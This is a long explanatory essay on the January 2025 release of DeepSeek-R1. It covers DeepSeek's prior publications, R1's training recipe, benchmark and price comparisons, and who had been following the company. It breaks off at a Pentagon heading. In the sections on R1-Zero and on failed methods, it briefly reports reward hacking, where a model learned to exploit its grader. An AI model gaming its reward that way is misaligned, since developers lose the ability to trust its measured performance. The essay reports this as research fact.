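# Why DeepSeek-R1 surprised markets and officials when its methods were already public

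## What was DeepSeek-R1, and what happened when it came out?

DeepSeek-R1 is an artificial-intelligence model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It writes out its working before it answers a question or solves a problem in mathematics or programming. On DeepSeek's own tests it roughly equalled o1, the model from the American company OpenAI that had led this kind of work since September 2024, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. On 27 January, a week after the release, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of their value. The same day, President Donald Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that many people called the episode a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and that others thought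 the reaction overdone.

Yet DeepSeek had published papers on its methods throughout 2024, and that December it had released and described the model it built R1 on.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This lets it answer questions, translate or write code. What it learns is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. R1 has 671 billion of them. The first and largest stage of training produces a base model, and later stages build on it. R1's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was released as part of V3 in December 2024.

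A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one. Developers get this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training shifts it towards those that earn a reward. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes rewards based on simple rules. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a compiler ran the code for programming problems against test cases. Answers also earned a reward for keeping the working between two set markers, but nobody graded the steps themselves.

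DeepSeek applied that procedure directly to the base model to produce a trial version called R1-Zero. During training, its share of correct first answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the reasoning it wrote out was hard to read and tended to mix languages. So for R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the better outputs, together with material on writing and factual questions, to train the base model again, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

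R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek (2025) called the model "fully open-source" in its announcement and released it under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) dispute that label because DeepSeek did not release its training data. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, they acknowledge that DeepSeek disclosed more about the training process than developers usually do.

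A model's final-run cost is the computing cost of the training run that produced the released version. It excludes earlier research, failed runs, staff and hardware purchases. The figure of about $5.6 million that people quoted in January 2025 was the final-run cost of V3, not R1. Export controls are the United States rules, in force since October 2022, that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first version of those rules. A revision in 2023 extended the restrictions to the H800.

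### The company

According to Mok's Stanford University essay, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, funded by his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used AI to make trading decisions. Liang had been acquiring Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, before either DeepSeek or the export controls existed. The Hangzhou-based company recruited mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Mok describes a flat organisation in which staff largely chose their own tasks.

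DeepSeek was small for the field, with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a newsletter essay written in the days after the release. Liang rarely gave interviews, but in a long one in Chinese in July 2024 he said that most Chinese firms were content to build applications on other people's models, while his strategy was to develop new model designs and eventually artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any task a person can.

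### How good it was, and how cheap

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results, in per cent except for Codeforces:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile among human entrants) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
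| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 |

In DeepSeek's table, R1 and o1 were about level on mathematics and code, and o1 had a small lead on science and general knowledge. Developers may choose tests that flatter their own models, so outside results count for more. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, measured 15.8% for R1 and between 20.5% and 35% for o1, depending on how much reasoning o1 was set to do. That gap is much wider than any in DeepSeek's table. An early version of o3, OpenAI's then-unreleased successor to o1, scored 75.7% even at its lower setting, though at a far higher cost per puzzle.

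Early users also tended to rate R1 slightly below o1, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of reactions, which Second Thoughts cites. Second Thoughts suspects that part of R1's reputation came from its presentation rather than its ability. R1 had a livelier style, and users could read its whole chain of thought, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and that it had hardly improved on V3 in software engineering. So "close to o1" is a fair description of R1 for mathematics and programming puzzles, but generous for other work. R1 came near the best reasoning model that customers could readily buy from an American company, but OpenAI already had a stronger one that it had not released.

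The price gap was far larger. Developers pay for such models by the token, a word or piece of a word. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a study by an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists the prices per million tokens at the time:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 |
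| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |

The finished o1 cost the same as o1-preview, VentureBeat reported, so OpenAI charged about 27 times as much as DeepSeek. R1 was also cheaper than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were general-purpose models rather than reasoning models. Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others to reach an answer. On ARC Prize's puzzles, R1 cost $0.06 on average and o1 cost between $0.43 and $1.31, or roughly 7 to 22 times as much. Since R1's weights were public, other companies could run it on rented chips and compete with DeepSeek on price. Taboga thought price distinguished R1 more than capability did.

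### The calendar, 20 to 31 January 2025

- Monday 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office, and US stock markets stay shut for Martin Luther King Jr. Day.
- Tuesday 21 January: US markets reopen. Trump announces a large AI infrastructure project, Stargate.
- Saturday 25 January: Researchers in Hong Kong publish a small-scale replication of R1-Zero.
- Sunday 26 January: DeepSeek's app reaches first place among free apps in Apple's US store.
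- Monday 27 January: Technology shares fall sharply. Trump speaks of a "wake-up call".
- Tuesday 28 January: The White House says that the National Security Council is looking into DeepSeek.
- Wednesday 29 January: OpenAI says that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of its models.
- Friday 31 January: OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

Because R1 came out on the day of the inauguration, some political commentators suspected that DeepSeek had picked the date to embarrass the new administration. Mercer and colleagues mention this suspicion and also the possibility that DeepSeek wanted to release the model before the Chinese New Year holiday. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, also released a reasoning model on 20 January, called Kimi k1.5, and reported a score of 77.5% on AIME, about two points below R1's.

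The app rose from number 31 in the US store to the top in a couple of days, according to Economy Middle East. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) instead dates the overtaking of ChatGPT to the Monday, a difference of a day. It adds that the app had been available since 10 January, before R1 was released. Reuters described the app as running on V3, so many of the people who discovered DeepSeek that weekend may have been using that December model.

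The first official statements were improvised. On 27 January, Trump told Republican members of Congress in Miami that he had been reading about Chinese AI companies over the previous couple of days (White House, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, 2025). He said a cheaper method would be good for American companies too, "if it's fact and if it's true—and nobody really knows if it is". The next day, the first question at Karoline Leavitt's first briefing as press secretary was about DeepSeek. She said the previous administration had "sat on their hands" and that she had asked the National Security Council about the implications that morning (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt*, 2025). Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had shaken a consensus that the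 United States held a strong lead in AI.

OpenAI's allegation concerned distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had raised it first in an interview with Fox News. Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*, report that OpenAI's statement responded to Sacks's comments. OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks and said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled its models.

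### The puzzle

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, with its weights, prices and a technical paper. US markets were open from Tuesday to Friday that week, but the big fall came the following Monday. DeepSeek did not change its account of how it had built the model between the release and the fall.

Taboga separates two claims that circulated about R1. One was that it approached the best Western models, and the other was that it had cost a small fraction as much to train. Investors took the second as news about future demand for chips. But the training cost was V3's, and DeepSeek had published it in December. On this reading, share prices moved on 27 January in response to a figure that was about a month old, which makes the delay look even longer.

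Why, then, were people surprised? The word covers three different situations, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The information may not have been public, so no amount of reading would have turned it up. R1's scores and price were not public until 20 January. The app did not reach the top of Apple's chart until 26 January, and independent tests of R1 could begin only after its release. Anything DeepSeek never disclosed was also not public, and the remedy for that would be intelligence-gathering or disclosure rules.

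Anyone could download the papers, but perhaps neither the people who were later surprised nor those whose job was to pass the papers on had read them. This is inattention in the plainest sense, and the obvious cure is to have more people reading.

People may also have discounted the paper, meaning that they read it and either did not believe it or believed it and did nothing. This seems to be partly what happened to V3. According to Second Thoughts, people in the field widely acknowledged in December that V3 was impressive, but interest stayed muted because attention had already moved to reasoning models. Discounting can be sensible. DeepSeek reported its own costs and nobody outside could fully check them, so Trump's "nobody really knows" was reasonable. Someone who has read the paper and still doubts it needs a way to test the claim rather than more reading.

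One event can be a surprise in all three senses, for different people and about different facts. A machine-learning researcher who knew V3 well could still have been startled by R1's scores, while a fund manager might have heard of neither model before the last weekend in January. Distinguishing these cases requires establishing what a given person could have known on a given date, which is hard to do. Mercer and colleagues write that V3's design was not unexpected, since its main ideas had appeared in papers over the preceding year, but they acknowledge that they say this with hindsight. The Second Thoughts essay reports a similar remark by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that DeepSeek's 2024 papers had shown where it was heading. Both comments date from after the release, when everyone knew which papers to look at.

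## What had DeepSeek published before 20 January 2025?

Five of DeepSeek's publications bear directly on R1. One way to limit hindsight is to take them in order and ask what a reader could have learned from each when it came out.

| Date | Publication | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | A design for large models that need less computation |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 |
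| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | The cheaper design at 236 billion parameters |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | A reasoning model to try online, without a paper |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1's base model, with its weights and a technical report |

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary language model uses all of its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of them. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%. This reduces computation but not memory, since the machines that run the model must still hold all 671 billion.

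Mixture-of-experts designs are much older than DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced two changes. First, DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones and activated more of them at once, which allows far more combinations for the same amount of computation. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 gives 120 possible combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 gives about 4.4 billion. Second, DeepSeek set some experts aside to run for every token. These shared experts can learn what is useful for all kinds of text, so that the others do not each have to.

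DeepSeek tried the design on a 16-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek's own earlier 7-billion-parameter model while using roughly 40% of the computation. DeepSeek released the model and described preliminary work on a 145-billion-parameter version. So a reader in January 2024 could have learned that the company had a way to build models with less computation and meant to use it at a much larger size. The paper was about architecture, though, and gave no reason to expect a reasoning model.

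DeepSeek-V2 followed in May at 236 billion parameters. It saved more than 40% in training compared with an earlier DeepSeek model, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a language model keeps of the tokens it has already processed. This record saves the model from processing those tokens again for each new word, but it takes up a lot of memory in a long text. Compressing it is especially useful for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

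V3 combined both ideas at nearly three times V2's size. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 256 others, and the router picks eight of those 256 for each token, according to *DeepSeek V3*, an online technical primer. DeepSeek also changed how it spreads work evenly across the experts. If a router keeps picking the same experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model slightly worse. V3 instead adjusts a small number added to each expert's score. This number affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get.

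This sequence supports Mercer and colleagues' remark that V3's design was not unexpected. DeepSeek had publicly tested the design's main parts at increasing sizes over the year.

### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

In February 2024, DeepSeek published the algorithm it would use for R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 7 billion parameters that scored 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 52.9%. They credited their model's score to GRPO and to 120 billion tokens of mathematical text that they had filtered from public web pages.

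Reinforcement learning needs some standard for judging whether an answer was better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that GRPO modifies, gets this standard from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, that learns to estimate how much reward an answer will earn. Training the second model takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the standard. Each answer then receives an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

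A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, "mean" is the average reward in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question four times, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
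|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training makes the model more likely to produce answers 1 and 4 and less likely to produce answers 2 and 3. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer, and it penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

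When only one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A single success on a hard question therefore has a strong effect. But if all four answers earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO thus needs a starting model that solves hard problems at least occasionally, which is one reason the quality of V3 mattered so much for R1.

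In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. Scores rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These gains were useful but small compared with R1-Zero's later rise of more than 55 percentage points on AIME.

A close reader of the paper might even have expected DeepSeek to train R1-Zero differently. Shao and colleagues used a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers, and it did better in their experiments than a method that only checked whether answers were correct. The comparison was not clean, because the checking method reinforced correct answers without penalising wrong ones. They also found that scoring each step of the working did better than scoring only the outcome. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used neither a reward model nor scores for individual steps.

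Shao and colleagues then examined what reinforcement learning had improved. They let the model attempt each question many times, then measured the share of questions for which its most common answer was right and the share for which at least one attempt was right. Reinforcement learning raised the first share but not the second. It had apparently made the model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes solve, and they doubted that it had improved the model's "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that their narrow choice of questions and simple way of sampling answers were partly responsible, and they planned to try others.

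DeepSeekMath, the February 2024 paper that introduced R1's training algorithm, GRPO, left open whether the algorithm could do more than make a model's existing abilities more reliable. This uncertainty is probably the best evidence against the view that R1 followed obviously from DeepSeek's earlier papers. R1's scores do not fully settle the question, because they measure single attempts and majority votes, not whether the base model could have found the same answers given enough tries.

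### The November preview

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview in a notice of only a few lines on 20 November, two months before R1. It claimed that the model matched o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's reasoning model, on AIME and MATH. DeepSeek let users watch the model's reasoning as it ran, and promised open-source models and developer access "soon".

*Reasoning Revealed*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the preview beat o1-preview on AIME, by 52.5% to 44.6%, and on MATH, by 91.6% to 85.5%. The two were almost level on Codeforces, and the preview was behind on graduate-level science, another programming test and logic puzzles. DeepSeek also published results showing that the preview's accuracy on AIME rose from 21% when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. So DeepSeek had reproduced o1's most important property, which was that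 the model did better when it reasoned for longer.

Readers could check these claims themselves, because the website gave everyone 50 free messages a day. One commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), a post on an AI discussion forum, reported the results of a day of experiments. The preview seemed exactly level with o1-preview in school competition mathematics, which made it unlikely that DeepSeek had merely tuned it to the published tests. But it understood a short story noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 did. This was one user's informal trial, though the results fit the pattern in DeepSeek's own scores.

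Another commenter found Chinese words in 10 to 20% of the preview's English reasoning. DeepSeek later reported the same language mixing in R1-Zero. But this would have been a poor clue to the training method, because users had also seen o1-preview switch languages.

DeepSeek published no model card (the usual summary of a model's properties and limits) and no details of how it had trained the model, as Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted at the time. OpenAI had not described its method either, so outsiders could not tell whether the two companies were doing the same thing. One commenter on the forum post thought DeepSeek's approach might be a dead end and the company might have to start again.

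The preview contained one strong hint of what would come next. *Reasoning Revealed* states that the preview's base model was smaller than DeepSeek-V2.5, an updated V2 with 236 billion parameters. If a fairly small model could match o1-preview in mathematics, the same training would probably achieve more with a bigger and better one. DeepSeek first showed the bigger model five weeks later.

### The V3 report

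DeepSeek (2024) released V3 with open weights on 26 December, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is dated the next day. The report describes the model's architecture and gives the training-cost figure that became famous a month later.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes distilling reasoning ability from the "DeepSeek-R1 series" of models into V3, so an internal version of R1 already existed. According to the report, the internal model's answers were accurate but tended to be badly formatted and too long, so DeepSeek had to combine them with more orderly material.

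DeepSeek trained both V3 and the R1 it released in January from the same model, V3-Base. It used an internal R1 model to help turn V3-Base into V3, so V3 could learn from R1 even though the released R1 was built on V3's base model. For a reader in December, this showed that R1 was already good enough for DeepSeek to use it to help train its flagship general model. V3's results were consistent with this. By DeepSeek's figures, it scored 39.2% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although V3 was not sold as a reasoning model.

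The report also described V3's reinforcement learning, which used GRPO with two sources of reward. Simple rules or test cases decided the reward for questions with a definite answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and a trained reward model scored the rest. A reader of DeepSeekMath could have seen from the V3 report that DeepSeek had moved towards plain checks of the result. The report did not describe how DeepSeek had trained R1.

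Even R1's price was partly predictable by then. DeepSeek had announced that from 8 February V3 would cost $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. R1 has the same architecture and number of parameters as V3, so a token costs about as much to produce with either model. DeepSeek set R1's price at almost exactly twice V3's. Nobody could have known in December that it would choose that multiple, but a price close to OpenAI's would have been odd for a company that was selling V3 so cheaply.

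### What was new on 20 January

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone could download the model, whereas in November users could talk to R1-Lite-Preview only through the company's website. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also released R1-Zero and six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It had trained the six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on AIME, slightly above the 52.5% DeepSeek had reported for R1-Lite-Preview two months earlier. It was small enough to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card.

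The second novelty was R1-Zero, which provided new evidence about training methods. Developers normally start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and then apply reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes skipping the first stage. DeepSeek gave V3-Base a template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, without any advice on how to reason, and applied its rule-based rewards. It avoided trained reward models here because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers.

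Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, and it began to go back over its earlier reasoning and try other approaches, though no one had shown it examples of this. It scored 71.0% on AIME, against 74.4% for the September 2024 version of o1. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7% and o1's to 83.3%. R1-Zero was clearly weaker at programming, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 against o1's 1,843.

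DeepSeek called its work on R1-Zero the first open research to show that reasoning ability could come from reinforcement learning alone. In DeepSeek's own experiments, however, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached only 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of the same kind of training. The same Qwen model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. Reinforcement learning alone worked very well on V3-Base and much less well on the smaller model, so R1-Zero's success owed a good deal to V3-Base, which DeepSeek had already published in December.

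The third was the full recipe for R1, which is not a case of pure reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained it in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions. Some came from prompting models to reflect on their answers and check them, and others from R1-Zero's outputs, which human annotators tidied up. Each ended with a readable summary.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** DeepSeek repeated R1-Zero's training on this better-prepared model. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, to stop the mixing of languages. This made the model perform slightly worse, but people could read what it wrote.
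3. **A second round of fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 produced several answers to each of many questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. That gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, reusing part of V3's training data, and then trained V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
4. **Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request.** Rules still decided the rewards in mathematics, programming and logic. For general requests DeepSeek used trained reward models, which judged helpfulness from the final summary alone and harmlessness from the entire response, including the reasoning.

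The later stages made a large difference outside mathematics. R1's Codeforces rating was 2,029, almost 600 points above R1-Zero's.

DeepSeek also reported what had failed, which saves other developers time. It had tried scoring individual steps of reasoning, which had looked better in DeepSeekMath. But it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. It had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations before choosing one. Language offers far more continuations than chess, and DeepSeek could not train a model reliable enough to guide the search. Other researchers had been pursuing both methods to match o1. A developer trying to copy o1 in December had several plausible methods to choose from, and the January paper showed that the simplest was enough.

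### How much of R1 was predictable?

By the end of December 2024, a careful reader could have worked out most of R1's design. Its architecture and training algorithm had been public for months, and its base model was available to download. DeepSeek had demonstrated a smaller reasoning model, promised to release the weights, and then mentioned R1 by name in the V3 report. Anyone who believed DeepSeek, which had released its main models before, could be close to certain that a version of R1 would soon appear with open weights. In *From Zero to Reasoning Hero*, a blog post dated the day of the release, Zhang (2025) writes that enthusiasts and experts had eagerly awaited it.

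R1's performance was harder to predict. The preview's results and V3's larger size suggested that R1 would be well above o1-preview in mathematics, but they did not establish that it would match the finished o1, which was much stronger than o1-preview. The preview's weakness in science and logic was a reason for caution, as was the long history of models that did well on published tests but disappointed in use. A sensible forecast in late December might have been that R1 would come near o1 in mathematics and fall some way short elsewhere. That would have been roughly right about mathematics and somewhat too pessimistic about programming and science.

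Even a well-informed reader could have misjudged when R1 would arrive. In the November forum discussion, one commenter suggested that a partial Chinese replication could be expected 6 to 12 months after each Western advance. Counting from the announcement of o1-preview in September 2024, that meant March 2025 at the earliest, but R1 came out in January, a little over four months after the announcement. The commenter preferred to count from the summer of 2023, when OpenAI reportedly made the underlying discovery, which would put DeepSeek about a year and a half behind. But OpenAI had not published the discovery, so outsiders could only guess at its date.

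R1-Zero was the least predictable part of the release. DeepSeek's earlier papers contained the algorithm and, by December, the rule-based rewards, but no evidence that the two would produce long, self-correcting reasoning in a model that had seen no worked examples from its trainers, and DeepSeekMath gave some reason to doubt it. Even a specialist who knew all these papers could reasonably have been surprised by this result. That specialist had less reason to be surprised that a Chinese company had a competitive reasoning model, would give it away and could run it cheaply, because DeepSeek had announced or strongly implied all of this before the New Year.

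## Who was following DeepSeek, and who was not?

Quite a few people had read DeepSeek's papers by the end of 2024, including AI researchers who followed them regularly. DeepSeek also had users among programmers, some attention in the White House, and code on US military computers. How much each group understood is harder to establish, because most of the evidence dates from after R1's release, when some people had reason to exaggerate what they had known and some officials had reason to say they had not been told.

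### Researchers and programmers

On a podcast recorded in July 2025, two fellows of Stanford University's Hoover Institution discussed whom DeepSeek had surprised (Economy and Zegart, 2025). Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security, met with computer scientists at Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the news broke. She realised there that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had been following it for a couple of years. Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist, recalled a similar meeting in Southern California with people from American AI companies. DeepSeek had surprised her and some of the other China specialists there, but not the people from the companies.

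Each woman was describing a single meeting, months later, and few experts like to admit to colleagues that something in their own field surprised them. Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), published on 13 February, collects earlier written comments from some of the Stanford faculty. Christopher Manning, who works on language models, wrote that it was no surprise "if you were actively following open-source AI", and pointed to the preview in November and the cost figure in December. Yejin Choi thought that once OpenAI's o1 had shown that a solution existed, others were bound to find it. But Russ Altman, a bioengineer who also has a post in computer science, called it an "unexpected demonstration" that better software could cut costs. Manning's claim, which covers only people who were following open-source AI, is therefore safer than Zegart's claim about "any of the faculty".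 Manning also remarked that DeepSeek's preference for rule-based rewards ran against some people's thinking, so even close followers may not have expected R1-Zero.

Evidence from before the release is better because hindsight cannot have shaped it. Angelo Calvello, a consultant writing in the finance magazine Institutional Investor, collected some of it. He counted more than ten DeepSeek papers before January 2025. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, began listing the company's research in December 2023. In June 2024, a Reddit user wrote that they had been using DeepSeek's coding models more or less since they came out. The forum discussion of R1-Lite-Preview in November is further evidence. These examples show that DeepSeek had an informed following, but they give little indication of its size, and most of the early praise was for models that wrote code.

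The Washington Times (2025), however, reported that DeepSeek's rapid progress had caught national security officials and many researchers off guard. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay on the national security website The Cipher Brief, says that many of the country's leading AI developers were surprised too. These accounts are compatible with Manning's if "researchers" includes both people who did not follow open-weight models and people who knew DeepSeek well but did not expect it to match o1 so soon.

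### The press and investors

Western newspapers did notice DeepSeek in 2024. According to Calvello, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote mid-year about a new Chinese coding model that had impressed much of the technology world. Its developers claimed to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chips. Around the same time, Andrew Carr, chief scientist at an animation start-up, told the *Financial Times* that a DeepSeek model's unusual architecture let it perform about as well as models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for less money.

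So most of the story that shook markets in January had been published six months earlier, but it was easy to miss. Thorbecke's passage began with "Separately", which suggests an aside in a column about something else. It named the developer as High-Flyer, the hedge fund, and used "DeepSeek" only for the model, so someone could have read the whole passage without learning that there was an AI company to watch.

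The Chinese press had published more about DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief mentions glowing profiles from 2023 that described the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence and even gave the floor area of an office, 1,950 square metres. The same essay notes that SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, had published several pieces on DeepSeek's capabilities. It acknowledges that picking out one company among all of China's technology firms could still seem very difficult.

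When the story broke, some journalists said that they too were surprised. The New York Times promised that its podcast episode *China Challenges Silicon Valley for A.I. Dominance* would explain how DeepSeek "caught us all off guard". The guest was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist and co-host of a technology podcast. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, a *Fortune* article published on 28 January, Meyer (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 in December and trained it for less than $6 million. Both details belong to V3, so reporters were evidently still learning to tell the models apart.

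Calvello points out that equity analysts are supposed to read technical publications for clues about which companies will do well, and that AI companies monitor each other's papers. He suggests R1 surprised them anyway because they believed that the American lead was too large to overcome, that raising more money than anyone else was itself a protection, and that the chip restrictions were holding China back more than they were. These reasons are plausible, but Calvello infers them from the surprise itself and has no evidence of what any particular analyst had read. If he is right, some analysts might have seen the papers and still not changed their minds.

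### The Biden White House

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, gave the most detailed account of what officials knew. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, he said that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its first coding system. "We read their papers," he said. He thought that V3 should have got the attention and that the media hype was unwarranted. He called R1 "actually not that unusual" because it only added reasoning to V3, and nobody would have expected that step to take much computing power.

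Buchanan's technical points broadly matched what a careful reader could have known by December. But he was also defending the chip export controls that the Biden administration had introduced, which was much easier if R1 was unsurprising. By March, critics were citing DeepSeek as proof that the controls did not work. Calvello quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to become more self-reliant. Buchanan said that he did not regret the controls for a second and wanted to tighten them.

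He also recalled that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, had encouraged the White House by saying that the company's biggest obstacle was getting advanced chips, not money or talent. That is a fair account of what Liang had said, but it was also the most reassuring part of the evidence for the people who had restricted the chips. An official could follow DeepSeek closely and conclude mainly that the policy was working.

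### What the intelligence agencies knew

Zegart's remark that DeepSeek surprised the CIA is hard to assess, because she gave no source for it and made it in a room of computer scientists, who would not be expected to know what the CIA knew. The Cipher Brief essay is more careful, acknowledging that outsiders cannot easily tell how much the intelligence agencies knew before V3 and R1 came out, since much of their work is classified. It argues that the agencies had probably not gone beyond initial research to warn senior policymakers, because policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

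That inference is reasonable but uncertain. An analyst may have written a warning that never reached the right officials, or that they ignored. An official who had ignored a warning would have good reason to claim surprise. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from one in which there was no warning. Both Zegart and the essay were also arguing for the government to pay more attention to foreign technology, and a CIA failure to notice DeepSeek would support that argument.

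Buchanan and Zegart contradict each other only if "the US government" is treated as a single body. The White House's AI staff and the CIA are different people, and no rule requires them to share what they read. Buchanan and Zegart were also talking about different kinds of knowledge. Buchanan claimed that his colleagues had followed the company and its papers, not that they had expected an app at the top of Apple's chart or a record fall in Nvidia's value. His account of DeepSeek mentions no warning from his office about V3 in the last weeks of the administration.

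Buchanan's claim deserves more weight than Zegart's on the narrow point, because he was there and she was not. It is also slightly awkward for him, since anyone who read the papers can be asked why they did not raise the alarm. Most likely, they saw nothing alarming because they thought of DeepSeek as a talented company that was still short of chips and behind the best American companies. They may well have been right about the technology without foreseeing how everyone else would react to it. The Cipher Brief's report that senior Biden officials were surprised seems to conflict with Buchanan's account, but these officials may not have read his team's work, or they may have known of DeepSeek and been startled by the reaction.

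### The Pentagon

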